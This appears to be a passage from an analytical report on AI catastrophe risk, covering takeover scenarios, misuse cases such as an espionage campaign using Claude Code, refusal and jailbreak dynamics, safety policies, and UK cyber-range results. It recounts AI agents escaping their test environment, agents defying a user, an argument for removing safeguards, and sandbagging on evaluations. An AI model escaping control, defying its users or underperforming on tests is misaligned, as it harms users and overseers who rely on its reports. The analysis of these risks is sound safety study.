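Simple systems do not adapt when people act against them. In 1988 many sites disconnected their computers as soon as they detected the Morris worm, although this made it harder for them to hear about repairs. By late the next day, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had published repairs for the software flaws the worm used, and by the evening after that the worm was gone from most sites. It could not look for new flaws once people had repaired the old ones.

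Slammer was even easier to block. Every copy sent the same distinctive message, and little important traffic used the same channel. Within an hour, many sites were filtering it out. If the worm had spread through the channels that carry ordinary web pages, the filtering might have done more harm than the worm.

But Slammer had already infected nearly all the vulnerable machines by the time the filters were in place. Its growth had slowed only when its traffic used up the available network capacity and it began to run out of new targets. Moore and colleagues concluded that people cannot respond quickly enough to a worm this fast, so defences have to be automatic.

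Knight had a similar problem. The SEC criticised the firm for having no procedure to halt its software when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, an automatic halt after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

The damage from a simple system depends mainly on how fast it acts and how long people take to stop it. Stopping it usually prevents further harm, though it can't undo harm such as a death. A capable agent may be harder to stop. For example, one of OpenAI's agents got around the controls that had blocked it from the internet. Intelligence matters most once people start to respond, because a system that can change its approach can prolong the harm.

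This also explains why the people who wrote both worms mattered so much. Moore and colleagues note that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped its noisy search once it had spread and stayed hidden on the infected machines. It would not have needed to be intelligent to do this, because its programmer could have anticipated the response, although programmers can prepare only for responses they foresee.

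### Many systems of human ability

To cause a global catastrophe, a system would probably have to overcome many determined attempts to stop it. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that a large enough number of AI systems with roughly human ability could do this, though people often assume it would take a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Karnofsky imagines that, around 2036, a company develops an AI system that can do any job a person can do remotely on a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so once training is finished, the company can use the same computers to run many copies. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age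 population, and they could earn money to pay for more computers and more copies.

Karnofsky then asks what would happen if these systems worked together to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would want to for later. The systems might persuade or threaten people into helping, hide their activity on a company's servers, or take control of robots and weapons that people had already connected to them. Karnofsky compares the systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

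A more recent estimate involves fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million such copies could do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though Amodei notes that they might have to wait for slower software or events in the physical world. The exact number may not matter much. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues that an AI takeover is plausible but doesn't depend on such enormous numbers.

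The most obvious reply to Karnofsky is that people could switch off the computers. Slammer could run on any unprotected server with the right software, but a large AI model needs powerful and expensive chips, so it could run on far fewer machines. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but expects that a large population of AI systems would find some property and servers that people could not easily shut down. If people had already put AI in charge of much of the economy, switching it off would also be very disruptive, as blocking ordinary web traffic would have been in 2003.

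A better reply is that a hundred million copies would benefit from their numbers only if they cooperated against people. Karnofsky assumes they would, but they might have different goals, or mostly aim to do their jobs. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both views, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in without instructions, but they were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched.

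If Karnofsky is right, a catastrophe would require less intelligence, but the other factors would matter more. Systems with human-level ability would need a shared goal, a great deal of computing power and enough access to protect themselves. Unlike the worms, each copy could notice that a plan had failed and try a different one.

### One decisive skill

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that people worry about superintelligence because it would have whatever abilities it needed to take over the world, and that a system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. The book chapter that the post summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic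 AI Risk*, adds that such capabilities could appear at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence.

Sotala also considers disasters that fall short of a takeover. An AI system has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it could achieve complete world domination. It has a "major strategic advantage" if it could cause a catastrophe, which Sotala defines as serious global damage with at least ten million deaths. A system might gain a major strategic advantage long before a decisive one.

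Sotala argues that competition could lead an AI system that wanted to take over to act before it was almost certain to succeed. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of success today. Waiting a year would raise that to 60%, but there is an 80% chance that a rival system would act first and prevent it from taking over. Waiting therefore gives it only a 12% chance overall (20% of 60%), so it does better by acting now, and even a failed attempt could kill a great many people.

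The reply to Sotala is that a skill is decisive only in particular circumstances. Sotala partly makes this point, noting that how good an AI would have to be at biological warfare depends on how well the world can defend against it. Slammer's 376 bytes, for example, would have done no harm if everyone had installed Microsoft's fix. A system with one outstanding skill also needs a way to use it. If it cannot plan, obtain materials or respond to setbacks, a person has to do those things for it, as with software that designs chemicals.

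Sotala's example of harm without superhuman intelligence is a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal, who could start a world war. That person is dangerous almost entirely because of their access to the weapons. The example supports the claim that a catastrophe does not require great intelligence, but also suggests that people could prevent some catastrophes by not giving a system that kind of authority.

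Sotala argues that an AI need not surpass people in every respect to be dangerous, only in the ones that matter for doing harm. This argument is strongest as an objection to the common reassurance that superintelligence is not a concern because intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. The models of 2026 already break into computer systems well enough to cause real incidents, whatever their weaknesses in other areas.

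### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object to the best-known argument that AI could end humanity. In their version, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

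Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning between its premises. For example, "banks lend money" and "this river has two banks" don't imply that the river lends money.

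They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe if both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. For example, someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could decide that this was a strange way to spend a life. A system that surpassed people in general intelligence should be able to change its goals in the same way.

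Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would get out of control if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess and Go far better than any human, but they have no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask how such a system could act outside its game and endanger humanity.

A defender of the argument can answer the point about general intelligence by saying that a system able to change its goal may have no reason to. When people reconsider a goal, they usually judge it by their other values, such as sympathy or a wish for respect. A system without such values might think carefully about its goal and find nothing wrong with it. Müller and Cannon would reply that people do revise their goals, and that anyone who expects a more intelligent system not to must explain why. But the fact that people sometimes improve their goals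 by reflection does not show that every intelligent system would, or that its new goals would be compatible with human survival.

In the chess example, AlphaZero cannot act outside its game because its skill is narrow, not because its intelligence is instrumental. An agent with broad skills can pursue a fixed goal in many settings. OpenAI's agents, for example, left the environment OpenAI had built for them without having to question their goal of passing a test. The incident does not prove the first premise, because the agents were not superintelligent and people regained control. But it shows that a system can go far beyond its assigned setting using only the kind of intelligence the orthogonality thesis describes.

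Müller and Cannon dispute the claim that AI could end humanity, but they accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly. Their argument therefore does not rule out a disaster on the scale of Sotala's ten million deaths, which could happen without a system permanently escaping human control.

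## When people supply the goal

An AI system without a harmful goal of its own can still do harm if a person supplies one. In misuse, of the two parts of Singer's formula, the person supplies the intent and the system supplies some of the ability. Müller and Cannon accept that misuse is one of the dangers of AI.

Suppose one person in a million wants to commit mass murder and one in 100,000 has the skill to do it. If the two were unrelated, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 people who wanted to, but probably nobody who also had the skill. If a new tool gave the skill to one person in 100, about 80 people would have both. These figures are invented, and skill and intent are not really independent, because people who spend years learning a difficult trade usually have something to lose. But the example shows how a tool can make mass murder more likely without making anyone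 more malicious.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Aum had hoped to kill far more people.

The sect fell even further short with biological weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its programme as the most extensive uncovered outside a government. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) notes that Aum had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. The sect still never made a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. Rosenau takes this failure as a sign that such weapons may be much harder for terrorists to make than many people had thought. They had claimed it would be easy,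 at least compared with making nuclear weapons.

Bleek concludes that repeated setbacks did not dissuade the Aum sect. Its intent stayed extreme throughout, so its limited skill is the most likely reason the toll was not much higher.

Aum Shinrikyo is still only one group. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it a key data point because there are so few others, and adds that most writers had concentrated on the sect's chemical attacks or its strange beliefs. The fullest history, CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), came from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, whose team interviewed key members, some of them on death row. Even a detailed history can't show whether another group with the same money would have hired better scientists, or how Aum would have done with an AI system to explain its mistakes. Its members would still have had to do the laboratory work themselves.

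### Drug-design software with its scoring reversed

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with software that normally helps chemists find new medicines. The software proposes molecules and scores them, taking points off for predicted toxicity. The team reversed that part of the scoring, so that predicted toxicity added points. The software proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

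*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, reports that some of the candidates were known chemical-warfare agents and others were new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic. The software had no goals about the world and no concept of a weapon. It searched for high scores equally well whether toxicity lowered or raised them, which makes it a simple illustration of the orthogonality thesis.

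The software could list molecules but not make them, which left all the practical work of producing a weapon to people. Nobody made or tested any of the candidates, so their toxicity remains a prediction. The review concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how productive the resulting search was, but not how toxic the molecules were.

Aum's history suggests that this practical work matters more than the list. Chemists had known about sarin since 1938, so the sect did not fail for lack of a candidate. Thousands of new candidates would have done little to help a group that struggled with known agents, although they might be more useful to a government laboratory with skilled chemists.

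An AI agent can do much more of the work when the whole job takes place on computers, as it does in hacking.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

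People chose the targets. Software the group had written then divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude Code. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried out stolen credentials. Once inside, it searched databases and sorted the data by intelligence value. It also kept detailed notes, so the operators could stop and resume days later.

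The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to steal. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it.

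Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures the AI's share of the effort but not who was responsible for the outcome, because people can do little of the work and still choose its goal.

Claude mainly contributed labour. The group relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers use every day, and put its own effort into connecting them to the model. This let a few people run many intrusions at once, at several operations a second. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

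Some security specialists disputed how new and how autonomous the campaign was. Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get such dependable work from models that frustrate everyone else.

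Anthropic's account partly supports these critics, since it describes ordinary tools, frequent errors and only a few successes. Nobody outside the company could check the estimate of 80% to 90%, because only Anthropic had the records of what Claude did. The estimate matters less now that other investigators have documented similar attacks from their own evidence.

### One operator and nine government agencies

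Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of AI. Investigators recovered the attacker's records from servers the attacker had used, so this evidence does not depend on an AI company's account. Check Point Research, part of a security company, reports that the operator wrote 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions and that AI carried out 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt.

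The breach affected tax records, the civil registry, vehicle records, patients' files and electoral systems. Claude Code again did much of the hands-on work, including writing code to exploit weaknesses and mapping the agencies' networks. This is probably the most significant documented case of misuse in 2026, because it affected so many people's records and took so few people to carry out.

In a later, more autonomous case, Google reported in November that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it believes is the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The hackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security fix to identify what the fix had repaired, then automatically attacked sites that had not installed it. The system was fast but left obvious traces. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*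 (Otto, 2026) reports that the stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

People still built that system and chose its goal, even though it did the work without them. Its full automation suggests that the unreliability Anthropic described a year earlier is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for attackers who can try many targets and don't mind if most attempts fail.

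Reports of such attacks are becoming more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 177 AI-assisted attacks for 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. The share in which AI did some of the attacking itself rose from 16% to 45%. The tracker counts only published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators paying more attention, but governments are also seeing more of these attacks. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. In December, the FBI warned of similar attacks worldwide.

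The attackers' goals also affected how much harm they did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the charging current of electric cars at customers' homes. They wanted money, but someone who wanted to damage the electricity supply might have used the same access very differently. A Russian espionage group in the same report targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever security products began to detect it. The group wanted secrets, so it had good reason to leave its victims' systems running.

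Aum had an extreme goal but too little skill to achieve it. The hackers of 2026 had considerable skill, much of it borrowed, but their goals were mostly limited. In the worst case, a group with Aum's intent could easily get the skill it needed from AI.

### How much AI helps novices

Anthropic's September 2026 report asserts that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One example is a single French-speaking activist who took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Another is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations and had two undergraduates among its operators.

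These cases are suggestive, but they don't show what the same people could have done without AI. One of the undergraduates had already worked as an intern at a security company. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out less for their technical skill than for how well they coordinate the AI's work. That analysis covers only people who were caught, and it has no comparison group either.

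*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on a trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to use language models, while the rest had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. With so few successes, two more people finishing in the language model group would have reversed the order. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The group with language models did better on four out of five tasks, and the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

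The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. It is also out of date, because current models are much more capable and might be better at explaining why an experiment failed.

AI will probably help novice hackers more than novice biologists. A hacker can hand the entire job to an agent, as the operator in Mexico largely did, but a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, with a model only advising. Aum's failures were in this kind of laboratory work. How long the difference lasts will depend partly on whether laboratories let AI run their equipment.

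### Refusal as a barrier

The model's own goals and propensities still matter when someone asks it for help. A model strongly disposed to refuse harmful requests can block a person who lacks the skill to act alone, just as a locksmith who refuses to help can stop a burglar who can't pick locks.

Misuse complicates the idea that alignment makes capable systems safe. A model that faithfully pursued whatever each user wanted would be aligned with its users, but it would help a terrorist group like Aum Shinrikyo as readily as it would help a hospital. To prevent misuse, a model has to take into account the interests of people other than its user.

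Even an AI system disposed not to help criminals can be tricked into helping them. The spying group of 2025 told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into jobs that each looked harmless on its own. Claude may have kept its disposition throughout, because as far as it could tell, it was not helping criminals. Anthropic eventually detected the group from a sustained pattern of activity across many sessions, which Claude could not see from within a single session.

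Attackers can also keep trying. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a model's refusals, someone who tries 100 rewordings has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Rare lapses are a bigger problem for misuse than for accidents, because attackers look for them. Developers can limit the number of tries by banning accounts.

Bans work less well when attackers use someone else's account. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Restricting who can use a model at all may work better. Another group in the September report tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

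None of these barriers protects a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model. In 2023, *BadLlama* reported that the safety training of a version of Llama 2, a model Meta had released openly, could be undone for less than $200 while the model kept its general abilities. Refusal is a propensity, and brief retraining can remove it without removing the capability. Nobody can ban a user who runs the model on their own computer, either. The system that Google described in November used locally hosted models alongside the leading commercial ones.

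Refusals in commercial models therefore protect the public mainly against attackers who need more than open models can give them. The value of that protection depends on how far open models lag behind commercial ones. A refusal that keeps a dangerous ability from most people for a year gives defenders a year to prepare, which helps only if they use it. A developer that plans to release a model's weights has to judge the model by its capabilities, because it cannot count on the model's good behaviour.

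### Whether resistance to misuse causes misalignment

In November 2026, simeon_c argued in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that training a model to resist misuse can itself make it misaligned.

The title refers to an incident a few days earlier in which AI agents defied simeon_c's cofounder, who goes by Davidad. It is a play on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer refuses to let an astronaut called Dave back in. At first simeon_c did not connect the agents' behaviour with safeguards, but after two days came to see it as a direct result of them.

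People try hard to get around refusals, and simeon_c argues that a model has to be more suspicious than any human to withstand long, clever and deliberate manipulation on any wording of a forbidden request. simeon_c thinks developers can achieve this only by embedding the resistance deep in the model's values, and that the suspicion then spreads to anything close to the forbidden subject. On this view, a user with a legitimate cybersecurity task ends up with an agent that treats them as an enemy and may take drastic steps against them. simeon_c calls the underlying damage "local traumas".

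simeon_c weakly believes that filters outside the model might cause a milder form of the problem. If a filter ends an agent's session when it detects something suspicious, the agent has a reason to avoid setting it off, much as Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off.

On this basis, simeon_c would remove most safeguards against hacking, including filters that end a session. For biology, simeon_c would keep the external filters but remove the training that changes the model's values. On hacking, simeon_c concedes that the change would give low-skilled attackers more help, but expects companies to adopt AI for defence faster and points out that sophisticated attackers already get around the safeguards.

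Part of this is plausible. The research on emergent misalignment showed that training on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on many others, and training a model to refuse might do the same. Anthropic also agrees that defenders need strong hacking abilities, and used Claude extensively to investigate the 2025 campaign.

But the post doesn't compare models with and without this training, and one incident cannot show what caused it. simeon_c also sees a warning in the number of recent incidents that involved cybersecurity tests. A simpler explanation is that models in those tests were told to hack, with their usual cyber safeguards off and, in some cases, an accidental internet connection. Mythos 5 also went wrong by believing too readily that its targets were simulated, and more suspicion would have led it to stop. simeon_c could answer, correctly, that switching off a filter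 for a test does not undo what earlier training did to the model's values. That is a reason to run the comparison, but it is not yet evidence for the conclusion.

simeon_c does propose experiments. One would give models a range of tasks, from ones close to hacking to ones that have nothing to do with it, and measure whether they act against their users more often as the subject gets closer. This would be a good test, and people outside the AI companies could run it. It would need to use equally difficult tasks throughout, since models also behave worse when they get stuck. Another would vary the trained refusals and the external filters separately. Comparing Fable with Mythos could help only with the filters, because the two share the same underlying model.

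A further proposal is much less convincing. simeon_c suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI should estimate what share of serious attacks already use commercial models, and that if it is more than half, removing those models' safeguards would be an obvious choice. But a count of successful attacks leaves out the ones that safeguards stopped. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with commercial models, and safeguards stop 900 that would otherwise have succeeded. Another 50 attacks succeed using open models. Commercial models then account for 100 of the 150 successful attacks, well over half, but removing the safeguards would raise the total from 150 to 1,050.

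Nobody knows how many attacks safeguards prevent. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no cases of malicious hacking involving its Fable or Mythos models, but many involving models with weaker safeguards. This fits the view that strong safeguards work, though fewer people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. WDBO reports that the company has also blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

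The balance is probably different for each kind of harm. A company can often repair a hacked system, and the skills attackers use to find a weakness also help the company's own staff find it first. An epidemic is much harder to reverse, and a vaccine takes longer to produce than a software fix. If training against misuse turns out to make models hostile towards their users, the case for relaxing it will be stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, and simeon_c makes roughly the same distinction.

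## Measuring and limiting capability compared with testing and shaping goals

A developer can make a dangerous AI system less able to do harm or less inclined to do it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the first approach capability control and the second motivation selection. Capability control includes restricting a system's contact with the outside world, keeping it deliberately weak, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious. Motivation selection includes giving a system explicit rules or modest aims, or starting with one that already has acceptable motives and making it more intelligent.

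Bostrom's first category, capability control, includes both limits on a system's ability and limits on its access, such as boxing, which this report treats separately. Carlsmith divides the methods into option control, which shapes what an agent could achieve by behaving well or badly, and motivation control, which shapes how much it wants each result. Carlsmith thinks writers on alignment have focused too much on the extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or defences that would hold even if the AI had the worst possible motives. Societies use both kinds of control on people without relying on either extreme, by making crime hard to get away with and teaching children that it is wrong.

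Two partial measures can work together when neither is enough alone. Carlsmith's framework shows this with the agent from the earlier example, which values successful power-seeking at 10, failure at −5 and obedience at 2. This time it starts with a 70% chance of success:

| Measures | Chance of success | Cost of the steps | Value of going rogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1 | 4.5 | Defects |
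| Better monitoring | 60% | 1 | 3 | Defects |
| Stronger inhibitions | 70% | 3 | 2.5 | Defects |
| Both | 60% | 3 | 1 | Obeys |

But a developer can rely on such a combination only if they know roughly what the agent can do and what it values, and one of these is harder to find out than the other.

### Capability thresholds

The largest AI companies base their safety policies mainly on capability thresholds. A company describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and adds protections when it can no longer rule the ability out.

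Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- being able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams

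The sabotage threshold depends on access as well as capability, because it applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. The research threshold is the most precise. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, they would instead make it 81 times as effective.

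OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It sets two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general aim.

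Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Stix and colleagues note that the company has committed to assessing abilities that could help a model "undermine human control". According to Winsome Marketing, a later update added a level for harmful manipulation and more detailed plans for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical in cybersecurity.

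The higher rating led mainly to stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through.

Competition also weakens thresholds as a limit. Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about this than to leave promises in place that a company will not honour. But GovAI worries that other companies will use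 the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it points out that Anthropic's risk reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

### Arguments from inability

A capability threshold is attractive because a system that cannot do serious harm is safe whatever its goals, so nobody has to work out what they are.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, explain how a developer could turn this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. They define scheming as pursuing misaligned goals both covertly and strategically, and split the risk into three parts:

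P(disaster from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(disaster, if it schemes)

A developer could argue that the model lacks the reasoning ability to scheme, that it could not do serious damage even if nobody tried to stop it, or that monitoring and other controls would stop it. Balesni and colleagues treated evidence about a model's goals only as additional support, because they considered the science "too nascent" to carry the main argument.

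An argument from inability can be very strong, but the risk may rise sharply once it fails. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model can scheme, a 30% chance that it would if it could, and a 50% chance that the result would be disastrous. The total risk is 0.3%. If the next model can certainly scheme and the other two estimates stay the same, the risk is 15%, 50 times as high. An error in the 30% guess about the model's goals, which would have hardly changed the total risk before, could now change it a great deal.

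In its policy, Anthropic says it expects early safety cases about sabotage to be fairly simple and to "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, safety cases would probably also need restrictions on what the model can access, monitoring, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or sabotage.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not have to rely on that judgement alone.

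### The UK institute's test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the clearest evidence of how quickly the argument that AI models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities can become outdated. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In November 2024, it published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. Earlier that year, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

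A cyber range called The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

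The simulated company was an easy target because its network had known weaknesses, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts.

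AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate Windows networks for offices, administrators and researchers. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. The model starts on an attacker's computer without login details and has to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account on the research network.

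AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had beaten the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

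Several test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against harmful hacking.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for attacks and responding.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well inside the simulation.
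- The software lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could skip a stage of the attack.

The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today, so the results do not show that either model could break into any well-run business. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a range that AISI designed to be hard, so the difference between the models is real. The newer models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

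A developer that based its safety case on a model's failure at The Last Ones would have needed a new argument in April. If it had then switched to citing failure at Zero Energy, that argument would also have stopped holding by December.

Forecasting how long a limit will last is also difficult. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, in hours of expert work. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and that by February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Suppose a developer's safety case holds until the horizon quadruples, which takes two doublings. The developer would have 16 months on the first estimate and just over nine on the second. Progress with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was then faster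 than even the second estimate implied.

Disaster does not necessarily follow when developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. But once a model has the ability, safety depends on other things, such as its safeguards, its goals, or how well its possible targets defend themselves.

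### Lower bounds on ability

A model that passes a capability test can do the task under those conditions. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have drawn out its best performance.

An agent's measured ability depends heavily on how much computing power testers allow it. AISI has found that allowing more raises agents' scores and changes how fast the best models seem to be improving. Zorz reports that AISI thought better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might each improve the Zero Energy results.

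Simple omissions in testing can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

A model might also fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues describe a model with very dangerous hacking skills that deliberately underperforms so that its developer rates it as a medium risk. Sandbagging would undermine the usual advantage of capability evidence, because the test result would then depend on the model's goals.

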